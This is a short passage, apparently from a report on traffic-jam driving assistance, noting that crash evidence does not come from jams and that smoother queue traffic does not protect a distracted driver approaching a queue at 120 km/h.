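None of the crash evidence comes specifically from traffic jams, where the evidence is about braking, speed and driver interventions. Smoother traffic should prevent some minor collisions inside the queue, but it has no direct effect on a driver who is looking at a screen while approaching the back of the queue at 120 km/h.
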